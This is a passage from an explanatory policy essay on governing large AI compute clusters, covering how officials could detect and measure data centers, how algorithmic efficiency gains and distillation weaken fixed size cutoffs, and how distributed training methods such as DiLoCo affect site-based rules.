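Unlike Epoch AI, a government can demand records. Chip sales are the obvious place to start because few companies make the chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. It does not publish what each one bought, so Epoch AI has to work that out from analysts' estimates and the customers' own spending figures. Officials could require sellers to report the buyer, type of chip and quantity for each sale.

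A government would see Google's custom chips a step earlier, at Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to some 2 million H100s.

Sales records should reliably reveal any buyer with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that many would cost more than $300 million, and sellers keep track of orders that large. But the records identify owners rather than clusters, and an invoice may not show where the chips ended up.

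Officials can also compare customs records, since the exporting and importing countries should both record the same shipment. Epoch AI did this and found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Officials can infer from such a gap that their information is incomplete, but they can't use it to locate the servers.

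Neither source shows who is using a cluster. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, but says that the arrangements at any given data center are often secret. Customer checks by cloud providers would provide this information. The provider would confirm who the customer is and who controls it, then record how many chips the customer rents and for how long. Providers already need most of these rental records for billing.

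Because the provider runs the machines, it can detect a rental of 1,000 chips as easily as one of 100,000. Officials would still have to add up each customer's rentals from different providers, and the checks would miss companies that train on their own clusters. The American proposal based on the 2023 order covered only foreign customers, so it would have excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, the biggest renters.

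### Permits, power and satellite images

Officials can detect a particular site earliest through its construction. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, and owners need permission for much of the work. American data centers normally need air quality permits for their diesel backup generators and any gas turbines. The applications often list the number and size of the generators, and sometimes include the owner's name and a blueprint. The owner of a large site also has to ask the local utility for a connection, and the grid operator may announce the new load.

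Paperwork can reveal fairly small clusters. The smallest site in Epoch AI's September data is an xAI cluster of about 11,470 H100-equivalents, which occupies part of a shared building in Atlanta and draws only 17 megawatts. Reporters learned its chip count from documents the company had submitted to a county development authority. That was luck, though, and a company building a cluster of this size in another county might not have had to submit such documents.

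Plans also change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. A permit is therefore better evidence of what an owner may build than of what is running.

Satellite images show what the owner has actually built. Analysts look for rows of generators, a substation, and above all the cooling equipment, which in modern AI data centers usually stands on the roof or beside the building. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. From that they calculate the power of the computers inside:

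computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At Google's site in Omaha, analysts saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At Zhangbei in December 2025, they saw snow in the fan openings of some chillers and concluded that they were not running, because warm air would have melted the snow.

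The method can also produce large errors. When Epoch AI's researchers mistook the type of cooling equipment at Fairwater Wisconsin, they estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using images as an independent check on permits and company statements, which seems the right role for them.

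Permits, power records and images together should reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's researchers expect to miss many smaller ones. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt improved by about a third each year, so the amount of computing power that can fit under 100 megawatts is growing. At Aiken's ratio, a cluster at the 2023 cutoff of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 88 megawatts, which is already below the size that outsiders can reliably find.

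### Why the last step is an inspection

Finding a site is easier than measuring it. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site that appears to have 100,000 H100-equivalents could easily have anywhere from 71,000 to 140,000. About 11 of the 39 sites in the June count fall in that range. Their owners would have good grounds to contest a purchase order that relied on estimates made from photographs of cooling fans.

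Guessing which chips a site contains adds further error. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 because it had changed its view of which chips were inside. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 megawatts to 197. Someone inspecting the site with an equipment list could have identified the chips in a day or two.

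Inspectors can measure a cluster of any size, but only if they know where it is and have the right to enter. A visit to Colossus 2 would be unlikely to change whether it is classified as above a cutoff of 100,000, since the estimate of its size would have to be too high by a factor of almost 15. Inspections would be more useful at sites near the cutoff, and at smaller ones that appear in sales records without an address.

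## How better algorithms weaken a fixed size cutoff

A size cutoff limits how many operations a private cluster can perform per second, but not how much a developer can achieve with each operation. Better network designs, training methods and data raise that amount every year. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, although much of it comes from better data.

If the gain is steady, the cluster that a developer needs for a particular capability shrinks as follows:

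K(t) = K0 / g^t

K0 is the capacity needed today to reach the capability within a fixed time, such as two months. K(t) is the capacity needed t years later, and g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a task needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and g is 3. It would need about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. A company with 5,000 H100-equivalents could then do the task, and a cutoff of 100,000 would never have applied to it.

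Faster chips do not appear in the formula because H100-equivalents already account for them. Faster chips make a cluster of a given capacity cheaper, so more companies can afford one, but they don't change the capacity the task requires.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

Most estimates of g come from comparing models released at different times. One method picks a level of ability, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and draws a trend line through them. Another fits a statistical model to a dataset of compute, ability and release dates. Both rely on limited data, because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon become too capable for the benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare them.

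In the best-known estimate, published in 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues found that the pre-training compute a language model needs to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Ho's review of this and later work, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 64 around the threefold figure. Ho also acknowledges that the 2024 analysis wrongly treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any one time, which could have made the estimate much too high or too low.

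*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, by Aaron Scher, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing score fell, using models from 2023 to 2025 and including gains from post-training. The median result was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Individual results ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

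A critic objected that Scher had used unusually inefficient models, such as Grok 3, as starting points. Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B and still found 16-fold and 44-fold falls. Using Scher's data, the critic then predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year, but expected benchmark scores to overstate the true gain.

Experiments give lower figures. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without various innovations. Most made little difference. The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, the kind behind today's language models. The advantage of Transformers grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one.

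Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The 2024 estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 can finish in under half a minute, the gain over the whole period may have been only 20-fold. Ho takes the result seriously but notes that the extrapolation covers a factor of about 100,000 in compute.

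*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data contributed about three times as much as better designs, and together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, or about seven hours on one H100. The study left out post-training and synthetic data (text generated by other models), so the gain at the frontier is probably higher.

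Ho's own best guess, which covers all stages of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The table applies five values of g to a task that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today:

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 (Patel and Han) | 64,000 | 41,000 | 26,000 | 5.1 years |
| 2.1 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 48,000 | 23,000 | 11,000 | 3.1 years |
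| 3 (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 | 2.1 years |
| 10 (Ho's 2026 guess) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 year |
| 20 (Scher's guess) | 5,000 | 250 | 13 | 9 months |

The three-year figures in the last two rows are not very reliable because they assume that a very fast recent trend will continue. But even the slowest rate would seriously weaken a fixed cutoff within a few years.

The gain from better algorithms may not be steady either. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. Both helped more as training runs grew, so some of the apparently steady progress may have come from developers using the same two ideas at larger scales. A capability that already depends on those ideas won't take less compute to reproduce until someone finds a new one.

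### Why falling prices are a different measure

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question.

This is the price of running a model, which reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers as well as better algorithms. If g were 13 in the formula, a task needing 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only 46 after three years, compared with 3,700 at the threefold rate. Prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up.

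*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the contribution of algorithms by looking only at open models, where competition limits profits, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Its estimate of about threefold a year matches the 2024 estimate for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) warns that the agreement is misleading because the 2025 figure is for running a finished model. A cutoff on training clusters should depend on the training figure.

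### Old capabilities spread while new ones appear at the top

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain who benefits from these gains. In their model, hardware prices determine how much compute a developer's money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance that compute produces. Improvements in hardware prices or algorithms have two effects. More developers can afford to reach an old level of performance, which is the access effect. Every developer, including those with the most to spend, also gets better performance for the same money, which is the performance effect.

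Suppose the state owns a cluster of 1 million H100-equivalents, private companies may own up to 100,000, and a university has 4,000. Training a model with a new capability takes the state's whole cluster two months. If g is 3, a company at the cutoff can train such a model after 2.1 years, and the university can after five years. But by the time the company catches up, the state can do work that would originally have needed 10 million H100-equivalents, even if it has added no chips.

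A size cutoff can keep the most capable models in public hands, because the state's lead over companies held to a fixed cluster size grows if the state keeps enlarging its own clusters. The training compute of the largest models has risen about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the state keeps up that pace and g, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, is 3, the state's effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain) will rise about 15-fold a year, compared with threefold for companies at the cutoff.

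A larger cluster keeps the state ahead only if its methods are as good as everyone else's. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, two years of progress is worth nine times as many chips, so a state with 10 times the capacity and two-year-old methods would have almost no lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown observe that the largest developers attract leading researchers and increasingly keep their methods secret. If those researchers left when the state took over the cluster, the state would lose part of the advantage it had hoped to gain.

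Containing a fixed danger is much harder. If the danger first appears on a cluster 10 times the cutoff, a private company can reproduce it after about two years at the threefold rate and one year at Ho's (last column of the table). The delay would be much shorter if the danger first appeared on a cluster only slightly above the cutoff.

A better public model doesn't necessarily remove the danger either. Pilz, Heim and Brown think advanced models could find and help fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models exploited them. But attackers may have the advantage in biology, since even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one. They conclude that overseeing the biggest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". A government would have to use that time to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

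Some dangerous models may never need a large cluster. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown. A single H100 chip could do that in three days. The researchers expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon.

### Distillation: learning from someone else's model

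Developers can also use a strong model to train another with less compute. In distillation, a developer collects a teacher model's answers to questions and trains a student model to produce similar ones. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

The 3% excludes training the teacher, so somebody still has to do the large run once. Ho notes that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not let developers reach new ones with the same compute. Distillation therefore adds to the access effect but does little to advance the frontier.

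A state that owned every frontier-scale cluster could still lose control if it or its contractors sold access to a new model, because a company with a small cluster could buy answers and train its own model on them. Officials could check customers, limit the number of questions or keep the model inside the facility, but stricter limits would also make the model less useful to legitimate users. Publishing the model's parameters would let the company use the model without training its own.

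Chinese developers are using distillation to make up for a shortage of chips. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Reuters reports that the practice could weaken US export controls. It would weaken a domestic cutoff on cluster size in the same way.

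Several comparisons suggest that followers can stay close to the leaders. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. Yet Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than 10 times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer with a tenth of the compute and no outside help should be about two years behind. The comparison is loose, because other Chinese developers may have more compute than those two, but it suggests that efficiency is rising faster than that, that followers are getting help, or both.

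These gaps would probably be wider if the leading models were secret. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's own resources from what its developers get from the United States, including distilled answers, smuggled chips and stolen information. If a state kept its models inside a secure facility, other developers could not distill their answers, and the state's lead might last longer than today's.

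### Lowering the cutoff or tying it to the largest cluster

The obvious remedy is to divide the cutoff by g every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that as efficiency rises, the authorities must either monitor more compute over time or monitor a lot from the beginning. MIRI's treaty does the latter, with its limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

Inspectors can expand their coverage fairly cheaply, but an owner has to buy each additional cluster. A cutoff that starts at 100,000 H100-equivalents should fall after two years to 23,000 at Gundlach and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress, or to 1,000 at Ho's. Hundreds of data centers may fall between those two sizes. If officials wrongly chose the faster rate, they would buy facilities that posed little danger, while if they wrongly chose the slower one, private companies could already have the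 capability.

A training-compute threshold has the same problem. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP but allow that limit to be changed later. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, training an equally capable model would take less than 10^24 FLOP after about 15 months.

Instead of owning the 10 largest clusters, the state could move the cutoff with the frontier by owning every cluster with more than a tenth of the capacity of the largest. Private developers could then expand as the state did, but none of their clusters would have more than a tenth of the capacity of the state's largest. If algorithms improve threefold a year and both sides have equally good methods, that gap gives the state a lead of about two years. Officials could apply the rule without knowing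 g.

But a relative cutoff speeds up the spread of any particular danger. Suppose a capability now needs the whole of the largest cluster, and the cutoff starts at a tenth of that size. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, companies reach the capability in 2.1 years under a fixed cutoff. If the largest cluster also keeps growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, a relative cutoff rises with it, and companies reach the capability in about one year. The state could slow this by building less, but it would give up some of the frontier progress that the large clusters were meant to provide.

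### Testing models and restricting research

Tests could replace some of the guesswork about g. Government researchers could train models of different sizes with the best known methods and test them for dangerous abilities, such as finding exploitable software flaws. The smallest run that produced a dangerous model would give officials a direct estimate of K. The researchers would have to repeat the work often, and the estimate would reflect only the methods they knew, so a private team with a better method might need a smaller cluster.

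Hausenloy and colleagues argue that tests of finished private models may come too late. Pilz, Heim and Brown also warn that developers may overlook dangerous abilities, and that some abilities emerge abruptly after a small increase in performance. A failed test would justify stopping a model's release or seizing the model, but it would be a weak reason to buy the data center where the company trained it. Regular tests of private models suit licensing better than state ownership.

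Restricting research would slow g itself. Scher and colleagues include such restrictions in their treaty because a ban on large training runs would otherwise become less effective as methods improved. They would prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would enforce this through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Research is harder to inspect than chips because an idea for a better training method may exist only in a researcher's notes.

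Public ownership of the large clusters might slow research even without a ban on that research. Gundlach and colleagues argue that some innovations look modest, or even harmful, until somebody tries them at large scale. If the state alone could run those trials, private researchers would miss some of the best methods, at least until the state published them or a departing employee shared them. But the data improvements that Patel and Han measured showed up in runs that a single H100 could finish in hours. A government that wanted to stop such work would have to police ordinary computer science.

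Automating algorithmic research could make all of these schedules too slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that AI may take over this research relatively early, because it is mostly intellectual work. There are early signs of this in programming. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, and treats the rise as a sign of help from AI. If such help raised g from 3 to 10, a cutoff set to give two years' warning would give one.

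## Training one model across several sites

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given model. Distributed training, or training one model on chips at several sites joined by slower links, reduces the need to put those chips in one place. Officials who apply a size cutoff to each site separately are assuming that anyone who wants a frontier model must build one campus big enough to exceed it.

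### Exchanging updates at every step

Developers usually divide training between groups of chips through data parallelism, in which each group runs an identical copy of the model on different text and the groups combine their corrections after every step. A group's list of corrections, one number for each parameter, is called a gradient. If two groups process 500 passages each, the average of their gradients equals the gradient that one group would have calculated from all 1,000 passages, so dividing the text does not make the model worse.

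The drawback is that the groups have to exchange a gradient at every step, and a gradient contains one number for each of the model's parameters. Within each group, the chips also split the model's layers and calculations among themselves, which requires even more frequent communication. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes chips updating each other several times a second. Companies keep most of that traffic inside a site, so the links between sites mainly have to carry gradients.

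How much bandwidth those links need depends on how often the sites exchange updates. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, 16-bit updates and a link of 25 gigabits per second, which is the speed at which MIRI's draft treaty starts to count separate servers as one cluster:

100 billion × 16 bits = 1.6 terabits

1.6 terabits ÷ 25 gigabits per second = 64 seconds

If each step took ten seconds of computing, the chips would spend 64 of every 74 seconds waiting. If the sites exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, the chips would wait 64 seconds after every 5,000 seconds of computing, an overhead of about 1%.

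This calculation is simplified. Each site must send its own updates and receive the pooled result, which can double the time. Updates with 32-bit numbers would double it again, while 4-bit numbers would cut it to a quarter. Real links have delays and faults, and fast sites may have to wait for slow ones. A site with more chips also finishes its steps sooner, so the exchange takes a larger share of its time. Most importantly, the calculation leaves out the effect on the model. Copies that train separately for 500 steps diverge, and averaging them is no longer the same as training a single copy.

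### DiLoCo: many local steps and one exchange

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that copies of a small model could train apart for that long and still combine well. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". Every site starts from the same parameters and trains its own copy on its own data for several hundred ordinary steps. The sites then work out how far each copy has moved, average the movements, and use the average to update the shared starting point:

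average movement = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (θ_old − θ_i)

θ_new = θ_old − η × average movement

M is the number of sites, θ_old is the shared starting parameters, θ_i is the parameters at site i after its local steps, and η sets the size of this "outer" update. If a parameter starts at 2.0 and ends at 1.6 at one site and 1.8 at another, the average movement is 0.3. With η set to 1, the new shared value is 1.7, the average of the two copies. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked better than plain averaging.

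In the main experiment, eight copies of a model with 150 million parameters exchanged updates every 500 steps. The resulting model had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computing. Ordinary training with eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Training also worked when copies dropped out or joined. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of Llama 3 405B.

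DiLoCo in this form still sends its updates in bursts, and the sites wait while each burst travels. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), the sites exchange the model a few layers at a time instead of all at once, continue training while the updates travel, and compress each number they send to four bits.

With two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, this version matched ordinary training's loss of 2.45 (another measure of prediction error, where lower is better) after 250 billion tokens, or pieces of text. It scored slightly higher than ordinary training on two benchmarks and about two points lower on a third. The copies exchanged about 11 terabytes during the run, compared with 4,418 for ordinary training. The researchers calculated that training over a link of 1 gigabit per second would take 8.75 hours, compared with 1,097 hours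 for the ordinary method.

They also simulated a model with 100 billion parameters. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed about 300 gigabits per second between sites, while their method needed 1 to 5. The simulation ignored the links inside each data center.

### The loss of quality

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues tested whether DiLoCo works as well for larger models. They trained models with between 35 million and 10 billion parameters, exchanging updates every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary data parallelism. A plus sign means DiLoCo did worse.

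| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | Not reported |

The penalty mostly shrinks as models grow, and with two copies it disappears. It rises with the number of copies, and even a small percentage increase in loss represents a lot of compute. In the trend that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, doubling a model's size and using about four times the compute lowers its loss by only about 6%. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses their results to estimate that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued to 10,000 copies, a run would need six times as much compute as a centralized one, but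 that extrapolates very far beyond eight copies.

Charles and colleagues used simulations to estimate the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 95% of the time while training a model the size of Llama 3 405B. Ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second. DiLoCo needed 34 with an exchange every 100 steps and 13 with one every 300. Nobody in these studies trained a model of that size with DiLoCo, so the quality of frontier models trained this way can only be forecast from results for models with at most 10 billion parameters.

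### One company linking its own campuses

A large company can avoid the quality question by paying for faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives the example of 23 data centers near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts, about eight times as much as Colossus 2. They would use ordinary data parallelism, with an exchange at every training step.

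The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites take about five seconds to process each batch of text. Epoch AI's researchers wanted each exchange of gradients to take no more than 5% of that time, or a quarter of a second. Light takes only about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. To send the gradients in the remaining time, neighboring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits per second, which is 240,000 times the speed of the link in the earlier example and 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

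The researchers estimate that connecting the sites would cost $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches, less than 1% of the cost of building the sites. A 100-day training run would take at most five days longer than on a single campus.

Companies have already trained frontier models on more than one site, though probably over shorter distances. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in multiple data centers, but the companies have not published how far apart those data centers were. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, and Microsoft plans a network of large sites in different regions for joint training runs.

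A company would train one model across several sites mainly to get enough electricity. A utility may be able to supply 500 megawatts in each of several places long before it can supply 5 gigawatts in one. But using several sites requires more permits and more complicated software, and it creates more points of failure. Epoch AI's researchers expected companies to build single campuses of up to about a gigawatt first and to spread out mainly when they wanted 10 gigawatts or more. Colossus 2, at 1,246 megawatts, fits that prediction so far.

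### Many owners pooling chips over the internet

The other kind of distributed training combines chips that belong to many people or small companies. Kryś and colleagues call this "decentralised" training and use "distributed" only when a single organization coordinates its own sites. The two share some methods, but decentralised projects have far less money. The best-known startups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, roughly 1/250 of what Colossus 2 had cost by mid-2026.

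Their participants also have far slower connections. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek's V3 at that speed would take about 5,000 years with ordinary data parallelism. These projects therefore need DiLoCo or a similar method.

INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, is one of the largest completed examples. Its contributors' chips, spread across several continents, trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging updates, so they were computing about 84% of the time. The whole run took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization could do in about 25 minutes.

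Kryś and colleagues note that models trained across several sites score worse than others of their size. Epoch AI finds that INTELLECT-1 performs about as well as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of compute to train. A developer with the same compute in one place would probably have trained a smaller model on more text, so comparing models by compute may be more informative than comparing them by size.

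By December 2025, the largest completed or active runs that Epoch AI had counted had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of the time. These runs included a 40-billion-parameter model from the startup Nous Research. A 72-billion-parameter run was still under way on Templar, then the largest active network. Templar delivered about 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 2,300 H100s at 40% utilization.

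The gap has been closing, because the largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will last that long, because the networks would have to attract an enormous number of chips.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak, with about 280,000 graphics processors. In 100 days, a network of that capacity could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's. The machines behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and a similar investment in AI chips could support a frontier training run. But people are paid to take part in Bitcoin, and nobody has shown that a shared AI model could pay them as well.

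These models will also be less far behind than the thousandfold gap in compute suggests. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer with a thousandth of the compute and equally good methods is about six years behind. If it grows tenfold each year, as Ho estimates, the delay is three years.

### What happens to a cutoff based on one site

The two kinds of distributed training affect a size cutoff differently. Linked campuses weaken it at the frontier, where it is meant to apply. Each site in Epoch AI's 23-site example draws between 300 and 800 megawatts. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, the smallest site would have about 355,000 H100-equivalents and the average site about 515,000. All of them would be above a cutoff of 100,000, but most would be below 750,000, the cutoff that would have covered only the five largest known sites in November 2026. Under that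 higher cutoff, the state could own every campus the law covered, and a company could still own most of the largest training system ever built.

Even a smaller group of sites could reduce the state's lead. Suppose the state has a cluster ten times the size of the cutoff, and algorithms improve threefold a year. A company with a single site at the cutoff would be about two years behind. If it trained across eight such sites with DiLoCo, and lost a third of its compute as Epoch AI estimates, it would have the equivalent of 5.3 sites and be about seven months behind. With links fast enough for ordinary data parallelism, it would be between two and three months behind. The state could link its own clusters too, but its lead would then depend much more on each side's total compute than on who had the largest site.

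Lawmakers can respond with a rule that counts linked sites together. The sites are still large, and officials can identify and question their single owner or coordinator. But owning only some of the sites would give the state less control than it might expect. DiLoCo can continue when a site drops out, so switching off one campus would slow a run without necessarily ending it. To stop the run, officials would need power over all the sites or over the company that coordinates them.

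A cutoff based on site size would not cover a network of pooled chips, because no participant has a site large enough to meet it. Even if officials had treated the whole Templar network as one cluster in December 2025, it would have been well below 10,000 H100-equivalents. This gap matters little at the frontier for now, but capabilities a few years old could spread through networks that the ownership proposals do not cover.

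Kryś and colleagues also warn of a "no off-switch" problem. In a true peer-to-peer network, participants coordinate directly with each other, and the network reorganizes itself when one leaves. A court would have no central operator that it could order to stop training. As of mid-2025, no training project had become fully decentralized in this sense, though some startups were aiming for it.

### Responses to distributed training

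MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the institute added a memory limit to its draft treaty because an earlier definition, based on computing power alone, did too little to prevent distributed training. The limit works because in data parallelism and DiLoCo each group has to store a full copy of the model and its working data.

This would not help a law aimed only at the largest clusters. A campus of 100,000 H100s has 8 million gigabytes of memory, thousands of times what a 405-billion-parameter model takes up at two bytes per parameter. The memory limit is useful when the threshold is 16 chips because groups below that threshold are so small.

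Scher and colleagues would also require countries to move their chips into fewer facilities if inspectors could not cover all the existing ones. That would reverse some of the dispersal, and it would be expensive for companies that had chosen their sites for the available electricity. Under public ownership, the government would probably have to pay for the move.

A customer could divide a training run among several cloud providers. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Each provider sees only its own part of the run, so providers would have to share information about their customers to look for it. Kryś and colleagues thought that work on customer checks and on monitoring chip activity was progressing too slowly to deal with the risk.

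*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI rules through hardware, also lists limits on networking equipment among the proposed countermeasures. Limits on links between sites look less promising given the DiLoCo results, because the method can reduce the bandwidth a run needs by a factor of ten or a hundred. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls apply instead to the connections inside a server and the speed of a chip's memory, which training still depends on when the sites are far apart.

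The same review discusses a more fundamental objection from the critic Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The review calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and accepts that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed methods continue to scale.

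The objection is convincing for networks of small owners, but much less so for today's frontier developers. A company that links 23 campuses still needs 10 gigawatts of electricity, millions of chips and thousands of kilometers of fiber. Kryś and colleagues also note that low-communication methods change where the chips can be, but don't reduce how many a developer needs. The largest companies can also adopt any method the small networks invent, so they will probably keep their lead.

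Governments might leave the small networks alone. Kryś and colleagues think intervention may be unnecessary if pooled training stays well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve in time. They add that pooled training could let organizations such as hospitals or carmakers contribute to a model without handing over their data, and that a collectively owned model could offset some of the power of the largest AI companies. The second benefit would be more valuable under a state monopoly on large clusters, since the government would otherwise control the only frontier models.

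## Reinforcement learning and inference: what counts as a training facility

In the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, chips can spend more time running the model than adjusting it, and developers can spread that work across many sites more easily. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by using more computation for each question. Both practices make it harder to say which buildings a law on training clusters should cover.

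### One round of reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer wants to make a model with 100 billion parameters better at mathematics. Some of the chips, the generators, run the latest version of the model, which attempts 1,000 problems 16 times each. A grader then scores the attempts. For mathematics and programming, the grader can be an ordinary program that checks the answer, while for an essay it may be another AI model. A second group of chips, the trainer, adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The trainer sends the new parameters to the generators, and the next round begins.

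Generating an attempt is inference, because the model's parameters stay the same while it writes. If the average attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the round produces 160 million tokens. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes roughly six:

generating: 2 × 100 billion × 160 million = 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP

training: 6 × 100 billion × 160 million = 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP

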